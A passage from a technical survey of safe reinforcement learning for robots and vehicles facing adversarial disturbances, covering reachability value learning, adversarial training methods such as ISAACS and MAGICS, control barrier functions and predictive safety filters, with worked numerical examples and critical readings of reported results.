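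*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's beliefs in the state, along with the positions and speeds of the vehicles. The robot's rule for updating its beliefs becomes part of the dynamics, so the opponent's actions can affect those beliefs as well as the vehicles' motion. A state in which the robot is close to the other car and wrongly confident can then count as unsafe before anything dangerous happens. Hu and colleagues report that safety methods often ignore a robot's ability to learn, which makes them too cautious. Their analysis lets the robot use what it learns while still accounting for deception. Including beliefs adds many dimensions to the state, so they approximate the solution with adversarial reinforcement learning.

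### An adversary that shares control

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, consider an agent that doesn't know the dynamics and faces an adversary with a policy of its own. The next state is

x' = f(x, u, d) + noise,

where the agent's policy chooses u and the adversary's policy chooses d. Their example is merging into traffic, where other drivers may respond to an aggressive merge by blocking it and to hesitation by closing the gap. The agent must maximise its worst-case expected reward while keeping its worst-case expected total safety score above a threshold b. As in a CMDP, the limit applies only to an average over whole episodes.

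The usual Lagrange multiplier fails here because the adversary that hurts reward most may differ from the one that hurts safety most. RHC-UCRL instead subtracts a penalty of λ × max{b − safety score, 0}, where λ is large and fixed. The penalty is zero whenever the agent meets the safety threshold b.

Before each episode, the algorithm uses its data to form a set of models that could still be correct, and then chooses two policies:

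1. The agent's policy is the one that does best against an adversary under the most favourable of these models.
2. The adversary's policy is the one that does the most harm to that agent under the least favourable model.

Each player is therefore optimistic from its own point of view, so both try actions whose effects are still uncertain. The data from the episode then shrink the set of models.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and total violation over T episodes are both of order

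β^H C^H H^1.5 √(TΓ),

leaving out some constants and, for regret, a factor that depends on the penalty. H is the length of an episode, β measures how wide the set of models is, Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C reflects how fast small errors can grow from one step to the next. If β and Γ grow slowly enough, the average regret and violation per episode tend to zero.

The proof assumes that

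- the dynamics, the policies, the reward, the safety score and the model's uncertainty all change smoothly with their inputs
- the noise is independent from step to step and rarely large
- the true dynamics stay within the set of models, with high probability
- every episode has the same length and starts from the same state, and the agent knows the reward and safety functions.

Even then, the bound is of little use over long horizons, because C^H alone is about 10³⁰ when C = 2 and H = 100. The violation total also includes only violations against the adversary the algorithm chose, whereas regret compares policies against their worst adversaries. The learner controls both players during training, so the method suits a simulator better than a real road.

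On two small balancing tasks, RHC-UCRL kept its total cost within the limit while an earlier algorithm did not. The earlier algorithm had no safety constraint, so the comparison is a weak test. Ganguly and colleagues describe their work as the first on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with an explicit adversary. Their claim seems right for the bounds, but ISAACS had already trained safety policies against an adversary in 2023.

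### Are worst cases realistic?

Mannor and colleagues object that in a rectangular model every parameter takes its worst value at once, "an event that rarely happens in practice". The lane-keeping example supports their objection. If gusts are independent and uniformly distributed between −1.5 and 1.5, a driver who always steers toward the centre will be outside the lane less than once in a billion steps. Yet the robust feasible set for these gusts is empty, so a designer who relied on it would rule out driving altogether.

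That probability holds only if the gusts are independent. A steady wind of 1.5 from one side pushes the vehicle out of the lane in nine steps, and real winds persist, as do worn brakes and faulty sensors. A designer who does not assume the worst case must therefore justify another assumption about how disturbances are related over time. A total budget on disturbances is one such assumption, but a steady wind would violate it too.

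Training against random disturbances is also a poor substitute for training against an opponent. Liu and colleagues found that a car trained with random errors was almost exactly as vulnerable to their attack as one trained without them. This matters less when nobody is trying to cause harm, but optimisation can make an agent fragile even then. Liu and colleagues prove that when breaking the constraint would earn more reward, the best policy that obeys it uses its entire cost budget. Any disturbance that raises that policy's expected cost even slightly puts it over the limit.

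## Learning a long-horizon safety value

Computing the safety value V(x) on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network, called the *critic*, to estimate V from simulated experience, much as ordinary reinforcement learning trains one to estimate future reward. The critic can guide the training of a fallback policy or be used to detect danger well before a violation. However, learning V requires changing its recursion, and that change can give a positive value to a *doomed* state, one from which no policy can prevent a violation.

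### The smallest margin instead of a sum

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates a sum of future rewards or costs. If the safety margin were used as the reward, a path with margins 4, 3, 2 and −1 would total 8, while a path with a margin of 1 at all four steps would total 4. The agent would choose the first path, which ends in a violation. Ranking the paths by their smallest margins, −1 and 1, would correctly favor the second.

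A designer can instead penalize each violation, but then has to balance the penalty against the task reward. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* on a *reach-avoid problem*, in which an agent has to reach a target without first entering a failure set. The agent was a particle that moved upward at a constant speed and could steer only sideways around obstacles. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target. Agents trained on the sum of the reward and the penalty did reasonably well when the penalty for hitting an obstacle was 1, but not when it was 0.1. Even with the higher penalty, they often passed close to obstacles, because near misses weren't penalized.

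In a second layout, with two thin obstacles, these agents failed to avoid the obstacles when they started below them. An agent trained on margins succeeded from almost every starting point where success was possible. The comparison somewhat favours margins, because the sum used a discount factor of 0.95 and the margins used 0.9999. At 0.95, an event 50 steps away has 8% of its full weight.

### Why the update needs a discount

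Without an opponent, the recursion for the safety value is V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(next state)}. A grid program starts from V = g and lowers the values from there. A network starts from arbitrary guesses and updates each one using its own estimate for the next state, so it may never correct a wrong guess. For example, a parked car with a margin of g = 2 stays in the same state, so its value must satisfy V = min{2, V}. The true value is 2, but −5 also satisfies the equation, so a network that starts at −5 will stay there.

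Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted update:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

With γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate moves from −5 to −4.3, then to −3.67, and so on towards 2, which is now the only solution. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. An update that shrinks every error by at least a fixed factor is a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting guess. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) also describes a later variant that contracts faster. These guarantees hold when the learner stores a separate value for each state, but not when it uses a neural network.

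The discount can be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at the current step, in which case only the current margin counts.

### A doomed state with a positive value

Suppose an agent is on a path it cannot leave, with margins 4, 3, 2 and −1, and the last state has a value of −1. The true safety value is −1 in all four states. With γ = 0.9, the discounted update gives the third state a value of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7. The second state gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.33, and the first gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.33) = +0.10.

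| Steps before failure | Margin | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | +0.10 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.33 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With γ = 0.9, a state three steps from certain failure counts as safe. A perfectly trained network would classify it the same way, so this is not a training error.

Raising γ only moves the problem further from the failure. If the margin stays at 4 until a failure with margin −1, the value k steps before the failure is 4 − 5γ^k. This is positive 3 or more steps before the failure with γ = 0.9, 23 or more with γ = 0.99, and 224 or more with γ = 0.999. The agent most needs to recognise the first doomed state on a path, but discounting is most likely to give that state a value with the wrong sign because it is the furthest from the failure.

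Engineers usually raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction. With γ = 0.99, each update removes only 1% of the parked car's error. Giving failures a more negative margin also helps. Counting back from the failure in the example with γ = 0.99, the value first becomes positive at 125 steps with a margin of −10, instead of at 23 steps with a margin of −1.

### Discounts that err in the other direction, or not at all

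In reach-avoid problems, discounting makes the agent too cautious. Let ℓ(x) be a target margin that is at least zero exactly when the agent is in the target. With the signs used here, the 2021 update is

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state) } }.

A run that ends before the agent reaches the target counts as a failure. Suppose an agent approaches the target along a safe path with target margins −4, −3, −2, −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the values from the last state to the first are 1, 0.8, 0.52, 0.17 and −0.25. The first state counts as a failure because its value is negative, even though the agent can reach the target from it in four steps.

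If the values are exact, a state that fails is never rated as successful. Outside the target, the first term is negative, so a state can have a value of zero or more only if the next state has a higher value. Values cannot rise forever, so the path must end in the target. Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds for every γ below 1, and that under mild conditions the set of states rated as successful approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

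A designer can obtain lasting safety by choosing a target where the agent can stay safe forever, such as being parked. With other targets, the agent may fail after reaching them. Learned values don't guarantee success either, because the network can rate a state as successful when the learned policy fails from it. The rate of these false successes was 6.6% for one car and 7.9% for another in simulated driving with a limited turning rate, and 20% in a simulated moon landing.

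El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount without changing the sign. They multiply the margin t steps ahead by γ^t, which for an agent that has to stay safe gives

V(x) = min{ g(x), γ × max over u of V(next state) }.

On the path where failure is unavoidable, the values are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and −0.73, counting back from the last state, so every state counts as unsafe. The update is still a contraction, and its results closely matched those of conventional methods in numerical tests.

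However, the value no longer measures how safe a state is. Over an infinite horizon, discounting shrinks distant margins to nothing, so every state that can stay safe has a value of exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps before an unavoidable failure with margin −1 has a value of −0.007. A network would need to be very accurate to distinguish that state from a safe one. A finite horizon keeps some of the margin but doesn't cover later failures. The theory also doesn't include an opponent.

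### Learning from many steps at once

A one-step update passes information about a failure back only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the smallest margin over the next n steps, together with the network's estimate for the state after them. It draws n at random, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. To obtain a contraction, it sometimes leaves out the final estimate, more often when n is large. This makes the value too optimistic, because the update then ignores anything after step n, but the error disappears as λ approaches 1.

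The test used a simulated humanoid robot that had already learned to walk. The network estimated whether the robot's existing policy would keep it safe, so it learned that policy's feasible region rather than the full feasible set. The table shows how often the network rated a state as safe when that state led to a violation.

| Task | Many steps | One step, discounted | One step, without the γ discount |
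|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.2% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Rough ground | 6.5% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Moving obstacles | 6.1% | 60.5% | 59.6% |

Removing the discount barely changed the results (last column), so it was not the main problem here. Chen and colleagues blame one-step updates, which spread information slowly. They trained for only 2,000 updates, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

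The advantage was smaller when Chen and colleagues ran the networks trained in simulation on a real robot. When people pushed the robot, the many-step network missed 20% of the unsafe states and the discounted one-step network missed 45%. When people threw balls at it, they missed 31% and 72%, respectively. A version that looked only two steps ahead on average missed 19% in the pushing test, slightly fewer than the many-step network. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings made the distant future harder to predict.

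### ISAACS: training against an opponent

None of these networks has to withstand a worst-case disturbance. ISAACS, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2023, adds one by training three networks together. The critic estimates Q(x, u, d), the safety value after action u and disturbance d. An agent policy tries to raise this value, and a disturbance policy tries to lower it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

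1. Draw a starting state and an opponent from a leaderboard of saved disturbance policies, favouring those that have won most often.
2. Let the current agent play against this opponent in simulation, and record each step.
3. Train the critic to bring Q(x, u, d) closer to (1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }, where x′ is the next state and u′ and d′ are the actions the current policies would choose there.
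4. Train the disturbance policy to lower Q and, less often, the agent policy to raise it.
5. From time to time, add both current policies to the leaderboard, let all saved agents play all saved opponents, and drop the weakest when the leaderboard is full.

Updating the agent less often gives the disturbance policy time to adapt to the agent. This matches the Isaacs equation, in which the disturbance moves second. The leaderboard keeps the agent from learning to beat only its latest opponent.

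Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on the five-variable race car, for which they could also compute the grid solution. The car had to avoid five obstacles on a straight road 1.2 m wide. Policies trained without disturbances, or with random ones, became much less safe as the worst-case disturbance grew. The ISAACS policy came close to the grid solution when trained against the largest disturbances.

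Compared with the grid, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, but it needed less than a thousandth as many numbers. Against the worst-case disturbance, the learned agent failed to stay safe from 10.4% of the states from which the grid's policy stayed safe.

### Using the learned policy directly, or checking it

A safety filter can use these networks in several ways. The simplest filter switches to the learned safety policy whenever the critic's value is negative. Another simulates that policy against the learned disturbance before it allows an action. The most careful version uses the learned policy only to propose an escape route and checks the route against every disturbance within the limits:

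1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by 50 steps of the safety policy, with no disturbance.
2. Add a controller that steers the car back towards this path whenever a disturbance pushes it away.
3. For each step, compute a *reachable set* that contains every state to which the allowed disturbances could take the car.
4. Allow the action only if none of these sets touches an obstacle and the controller stays within the car's limits.

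If the check fails, the car follows the last route that passed. A poor safety policy therefore makes the filter reject more actions, but does not make it accept an unsafe one.

| What the filter relies on | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
| Simulation against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Reachable sets over 50 steps | 100% |

The disturbance in these tests came from the grid solution, so it was close to the true worst case. Hsu and colleagues chose only starting states from which the learned policy could stay safe, so these were easier than average. The reachable-set filter also intervened more often than the filter that simulated the learned disturbance.

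The guarantee covers 51 steps, or about five seconds, from the last successful check. It extends indefinitely only if each escape route ends in a region where the car is known to be able to stay safe forever. The computation also uses a linear approximation of the car's motion. The experiment enlarged the disturbance limits by 5% to allow for the resulting error, and the guarantee holds only if that margin is large enough.

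### Why the training can go in circles

When two policies train against each other, an improvement in one changes what the other should do, and they may never settle. Suppose the agent chooses a number a, the opponent chooses a number b, and the agent receives

a²/2 + 2ab + b²/2,

which the opponent tries to make as small as possible. The agent's best choice is 0, because the opponent can answer any other a with b = −2a, which leaves the agent with −1.5a². If both players repeatedly adjust their numbers in small steps of the same relative size, they circle around this solution and slowly drift away from it. If the opponent's steps are four times as large, both numbers spiral in towards 0.

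*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this remedy and gives the disturbance policy a higher learning rate than the agent. It also includes in each critic update an estimate of how changing the critic will alter what both policies learn next. With an approximation for speed, each update takes about 1.8 times as much computation as in the ordinary method.

Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a real four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. Both policies trained in simulation for 1.5 million steps against pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged at the robot from different angles. The MAGICS policy kept the robot upright for the full 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS policy failed under a smaller peak force. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, and the person didn't pull in exactly the same way each time, so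 the comparison is weak evidence that MAGICS has a general advantage.

MAGICS also has a proof of local convergence. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rates are suitable, the three networks almost surely converge to it. Randomly initialised networks may not start close enough. The equilibrium is also only local. Small changes to the disturbance policy cannot make it more harmful, but a very different policy might do more harm, so convergence does not show that the robot is safe.

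### Combining safety with the task

The policies so far learn only to stay safe, and a filter combines them with a separate policy for the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy for both. If r is the task reward for the current step and S(x, u, d) is the safety value of the current policy, the joint value is

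Q(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(x) } + γ min{ r + expected joint value at the next state, S(x, u, d) }.

The safety value S caps the reward that counts toward an action's joint value. An action that has a high expected reward but leads to a violation gets a low joint value because its S is low. The algorithm learns S faster than Q so that the cap stays current as the policy changes.

In safe states, the ceiling should be too high to affect the task, so Rao and colleagues multiply the safety margin by a large number K. They prove that, for finitely many states and actions, training that starts close enough to a safe solution converges to the best safe policy if K is at least

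(2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that a safe policy can have in the robust feasible set. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be about 1,000. Such a large factor can make a neural network's training unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune K.

The proof also assumes that S is negative for every action that could let the opponent take the agent out of the robust feasible set. But S comes from the 2019 discounted update, which gave a doomed state a value of +0.10 in the example above. The assumption can therefore fail if γ is too low for the time between the decisive mistake and the violation.

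In tests on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances, the joint method's average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03. A separate safety filter was about as safe in most tasks but usually earned less reward. On a hopping robot, for example, it earned 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the joint method. Methods based on CMDPs sometimes earned more but were less consistent, and one had an average cost of 153 on one task. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guarantee does not carry over to the neural networks in these tests.

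Other recent methods learn a *feasibility function*, which estimates whether an agent can stay safe from a given state, and use it to steer a generative model towards safe actions. According to Rao and colleagues, these methods either need several rounds of computation for each action or compress the result into a faster policy, which weakens the safety guarantee.

### Where learned values fail

Errors matter most near the boundary of the feasible set, because that is where a filter decides whether to intervene. A reward-seeking agent often goes there too. The boundary can also be hard to learn where V drops sharply, as it did for the pole with gusts of up to 0.5. Neural networks tend to smooth out such a drop, which can give positive values to states outside the feasible set.

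A higher threshold can help prevent violations. In the race-car experiment, a filter that intervened whenever the critic's value fell below 0.05 instead of 0 had none. But Hsu and colleagues note that someone has to tune the threshold by hand, which is difficult before the system is in use. Without a grid solution for comparison, it is also hard to know whether the threshold is high enough.

A network may also be wrong about states it seldom saw in training, and an opponent can steer the agent into them. The 2021 reach-avoid work includes a game in which one simulated car, the attacker, tries to reach a target while another, the defender, tries to catch it. Hsu and colleagues took states from which the learned attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried 59,049 fixed sequences of actions for the defender. In 33% of the sampled states, at least one of these sequences stopped the attacker.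 In one case, the defender began with an odd-looking clockwise turn that led to a combination of positions rarely seen in training, where the network's values were inaccurate. The defender had to hold each action for five steps, so a more flexible one might have won from more states.

The learned defender had missed all of these winning sequences, so the attacker's record against it was misleading. ISAACS had the same weakness despite its leaderboard. Of the states from which its agent lost to the worst-case disturbance, 12% looked safe in simulations against the learned disturbance. More training may produce a stronger opponent, but ruling out a better attack requires checking every allowed disturbance, as with the reachable sets, or a formal proof about the trained network.

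## Overriding actions by looking ahead

A learned fallback policy protects an agent only if it takes over in time, and a safety filter determines when it does. The filter checks each action the agent's task policy proposes and replaces it if it would put future safety at risk. Shields built from logic are one kind of safety filter. The filters in this section mostly control continuous movement and differ mainly in how far ahead they look and what they require at the end of the check.

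### Correcting an action one step ahead

The simplest filters predict only the next step. Safety Layer, which Dalal and colleagues published in 2018, learns a linear approximation of how an action changes the next cost. It then executes the action u that

minimises ‖u − u_task‖² subject to c(x) + w(x) · u ≤ δ.

Here u_task is the proposed action, c(x) is the current cost, w(x) contains the learned effects of the action, and δ is the cost limit. The filter changes the proposed action only as much as necessary.

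Sometimes no action meets the limit. Suppose the car from the first section, which can brake at 1 m/s², is 14 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. Its task policy always proposes to coast, and a one-step filter checks once a second that the car will not hit the wall within the next second. The filter lets the car coast to 9 m and then to 4 m. On the next step even full braking would carry the car 4.5 m, so no action passes the check. The car had to start braking at least 12.5 m from the wall to stop in time, but the filter let it coast past that point.

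Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, compared Safety Layer, a *projection* method, with two other approaches. *Recovery* methods, such as Recovery RL, switch to a second policy when an action's estimated future cost is too high. *Optimisation* methods build the constraint into training and don't correct actions afterwards. The optimisation methods compared included one with a single Lagrange multiplier and another, Feasible Actor-Critic, with a multiplier for each state. They also tested their own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which trains the policy with a penalty on long-term cost and then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps to lower its estimated long-term cost.

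The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation after training, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | No constraint | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Single multiplier | Feasible Actor-Critic | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flying along a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
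| Moving around hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Safety Layer had more violations than Feasible Actor-Critic in every task. Zhang and colleagues blame both its linear approximation and its one-step view, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. They attribute Recovery RL's violations mainly to errors in its estimate of future cost. (Safety Layer and the single-multiplier method have identical results for the cube task, down to the margin of error, which may be a copying mistake.)

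USL did best overall, but in the hazard task it earned less than half as much reward as Safety Layer. Its action correction also depended on its safety training. In the speed-limit task, violations occurred in 38.9% of steps with correction alone and in 5.1% with safety training alone. This kind of filter works best when the proposed action is already close to a safe one.

### Control barrier functions

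A *control barrier function* h(x) lets a one-step check keep the agent inside at least part of the feasible set. The region where h(x) ≥ 0 must lie inside the constraint set, and in every state of that region the agent must have an action u such that, for every allowed disturbance d,

h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ β(h(x)).

Here f gives the next state, and β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. With β(h) = 0.9h, for example, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so it never becomes negative. Of the actions that meet this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the proposed action. In continuous time, the corresponding condition limits how fast h can decrease, for example by requiring dh/dt ≥ −0.5h.

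The difficulty is finding a suitable h. For the car, the obvious candidate is the gap y to the wall. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5y. The brakes don't appear in this condition because they change the gap only through the speed. In the terms used in the section on pursuit, the constraint has relative degree two. If the car is already going too fast, nothing the driver does at that moment can make the condition true.

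The usual remedy is to turn the condition into a new candidate, k = 0.5y − v. Its rate of change is b − 0.5v, where b is how hard the driver brakes, so braking now affects it directly. If braking were unlimited, k would work. But at a gap of 10 m and a speed of 5 m/s, k is zero, and keeping it from falling requires braking at 2.5 m/s², while this car can brake at only 1 m/s². The candidate therefore classifies this state as safe even though the car will hit the wall.

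A function that respects the limit is h = y − v²/2, the gap that would remain after full braking. Its rate of change is −v(1 − b), so full braking keeps it constant. The filter then requires

b ≥ 1 − 0.5h/v.

At 5 m/s, this requires no braking at a gap of 22.5 m, 0.75 m/s² at 15 m and full braking at 12.5 m, so the car slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. But this h describes the exact boundary of the feasible set, which is easy to write down for a car approaching a wall but very hard for a walking robot.

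### Checking a complete escape route

A *predictive filter* does not need a formula for the feasible set. It simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the agent safe forever. This set could contain all states in which the car has stopped short of the wall or, for a walking robot, a stable stance.

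This gives safety at all times by a recursive argument:

1. The agent starts in a state from which the fallback policy can safely reach the terminal set. This is its first plan.
2. Before each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy.
3. If the simulation passes, the agent takes the action, and the rest of the simulated run becomes its new plan.
4. If the simulation fails, the agent takes the next step of the plan it already has. The remainder of that plan still leads to the terminal set.
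5. In the terminal set, the known controller keeps the agent safe until the filter accepts another action.

The agent therefore always has a plan that has passed the check, even if every action its task policy proposes would cause a crash. The filter never has to find a new plan in an emergency, because it found one before allowing the risky action.

Step 4 fails without the terminal set. Suppose a filter checks only that the car will not hit the wall during one second of coasting and two seconds of full braking. The table compares this filter with the one-step filter and with a filter that simulates braking until the car stops. The car travels at 5 m/s until a filter intervenes.

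| Gap | One-step check | Three-second check | Check until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 m | Coast | Coast | Coast |
| 14 m | Coast | Coast | Brake |
| 9 m | Coast | Brake | – |
| 4 m | No safe action | – | – |
| Result | Hits the wall at 4.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 2.6 m/s | Stops 1.5 m from the wall |

When the car is 14 m from the wall, the three-second check approves the plan because it predicts that the car will still be 1 m away when the simulation ends. The check does not account for the car's speed at that point, which is still 3 m/s. If the car follows the plan, it will hit the wall within the next second.

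If the filter required the car to have stopped by the end of the three seconds, a horizon that is too short would make it too cautious instead of unsafe. The car can't stop that quickly from 5 m/s, so the filter would brake immediately, however far away the wall was. Lengthening the horizon would remove the excess caution.

The argument also requires the check to cover every possible disturbance. The reachable sets that Hsu and colleagues computed for their race car do this, apart from approximation errors. For a robot with dozens of state variables, such sets are hard to compute in time, and loose approximations make the filter reject too many safe actions.

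### The gameplay filter

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the check against every disturbance with one simulated match per decision between a fallback policy and an adversary. The method trains the two together, much as ISAACS does, and then trains the adversary further against the finished fallback policy. Before the task policy acts, the filter simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy for up to 300 steps, or three seconds, while the adversary pushes or pulls the robot with 50 newtons. The filter allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a low, four-legged stance without falling.

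The robot keeps moving while the filter simulates a match, so the filter begins each simulated match with the steps the robot will take before the result is ready. It then simulates the task policy for the next few steps and the fallback policy after that.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a real four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. In one test, a person tugged at the robot with a rope as it walked. In the other, it crossed a slope and two foam mounds, although it had trained only on flat ground. For comparison, they also tested a filter that relied on the sign of a learned critic, after tuning its threshold in simulation.

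| Controller | Safe runs with tugging | Safe runs on bumpy ground | Average time to cross bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |

The gameplay filter's advantage over the critic filter in the tugging test could easily be chance, but the difference on bumpy ground probably isn't. In all three tugging runs where the gameplay filter failed, the force peaked above the 50 newtons it was designed for. The critic filter failed in at least one run where the force never exceeded 40 newtons.

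The terminal set also mattered in practice. When the robot held the low stance, it withstood pulls of at least 140 newtons from every tested direction. A fallback policy that had learned only to avoid falling, without having to reach the stance, overreacted and flipped the robot before anyone pulled. In simulation, when Nguyen and colleagues shortened the matches from 300 steps to ten, the filter still prevented every fall but intervened more often. A version that only required the robot not to fall within ten steps did worse than no filter.

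#### What a simulated match can prove

If the robot falls in the simulated match, the adversary has found an allowed sequence of pushes that defeats the planned behaviour. If the simulator is accurate, the same pushes could make the real robot fall, and the filter can record the exact fall it prevented. A match in which the robot stays upright is much weaker evidence of safety, because a learned adversary can miss pushes that would have worked.

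Nguyen and colleagues measured this weakness by training new adversaries against particular controllers and playing 1,000 simulated games with each pair. The table shows how often the gameplay filter kept the robot safe.

| Source of the pushes | Games without a fall |
|---|---|
| Random forces | 84% |
| Adversary that had trained against the fallback policy | 42% |
| Adversary that had trained against the gameplay filter | 3% |

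Falls may have been unavoidable from many of the starting states, which would explain some of the falls in the second row. The drop from 42% to 3% is harder to explain this way, since all the games used the same starting states. The filter's simulated adversary had also trained against the fallback policy, so it resembled the opponent in the second row but not the one in the third.

The recursive argument therefore applies to this filter only if its adversary is the worst case, which the training doesn't guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the filter alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

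### Barrier functions from adversarial training

Filters that switch between a task policy and a fallback policy do so only at the boundary of their estimated safe set, where errors in learned values matter most. They may then switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*.

In their 2026 work on robust barrier functions, Oh and colleagues obtained a smoother filter from the same kind of training. They prove that the exact safety value V is itself a control barrier function, one that covers the whole robust feasible set. From any state in that set, the best fallback action keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance does. At least one action therefore always meets the barrier condition, and any action that meets it leads to another state where this is true. The filter executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

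min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

where Q(x, u, d) is the safety value after action u and disturbance d. It can evaluate this without equations for the robot's motion.

Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so a neural network generates one. Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback policy and an adversary with the method that Wang and colleagues developed for MAGICS. They trained the adversary further against many control policies, because the filter may choose actions that the fallback policy never would.

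On a pendulum with a limited motor, the region that the learned function classified as safe nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than the regions of two hand-designed functions. Oh and colleagues describe one of these two as invalid because its designers had assumed an unlimited motor. However, the limited motor in this test is still strong enough to keep that function's value from falling anywhere in its safe region.

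Another test simulated a four-legged robot under pushes of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 100% of 50 trials with the barrier filter, 38% with a filter that switched at the boundary and 16% with no filter. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot often made little progress. The barrier filter made smaller, earlier corrections, which left less time for an error in the learned values to cause a fall.

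The perfect score may overstate how safe the barrier filter is, because the pushes came from the same adversary that the filter used for its predictions. The gameplay filter's results show how much worse a filter can do against an adversary trained to beat it. The proof for the learned version covers only disturbance policies close to the trained one, and only if the trained policy is locally the most harmful.

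### Reaching a target and staying there

The recursive argument doesn't cover targets chosen only for the task, where the agent may fail right after it arrives. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a four-legged robot that has to jump across a 25 cm gap. The paper uses a requirement called *strict reach-avoid-stay*, under which the agent must reach the target without failing and, after first entering it, must neither leave nor fail.

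Their method solves two games in order:

1. Inside the target, it finds the states from which the agent can remain in the target and safe forever, whatever the disturbance does. This is the *stay set*.
2. It then finds the states from which the agent can reach the stay set without failing and without first entering any other part of the target.

The first game is a safety game in which the agent must stay in the target without failing. In the second, the part of the target outside the stay set counts as a failure, so a landing from which the robot is bound to fall no longer counts as success. Each game yields a barrier function, and the filter switches from the second game's function to the first's when the agent enters the stay set.

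Oh and colleagues compared this filter with one that only avoids failure and one that stops planning once the robot has reached the far side. Each filter controlled 1,000 simulated jumps while an adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force.

| Filter | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the target safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
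| Reach it and stay safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With the second filter, the robot crossed the gap almost as often as with the third, but in about 24% of episodes it reached the far side and then failed. The jump itself met all of the second filter's requirements. The first filter was about as safe as the third, but the robot usually did not complete the jump. With the third filter, a real robot also crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright.

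Simulated car races showed the same pattern. The target was to be ahead of an opponent, and an overtake counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds. Over 1,000 two-lap races, the reach-and-stay filter averaged 9.6 overtakes and avoided collisions in 98.0% of races. The filter that only had to reach the lead averaged 3.6 overtakes and avoided collisions in 56.8% of races, because it could get ahead in a position where a collision followed. The avoid-only filter was as safe as the reach-and-stay filter but usually stayed stuck behind a slower car and averaged one overtake.

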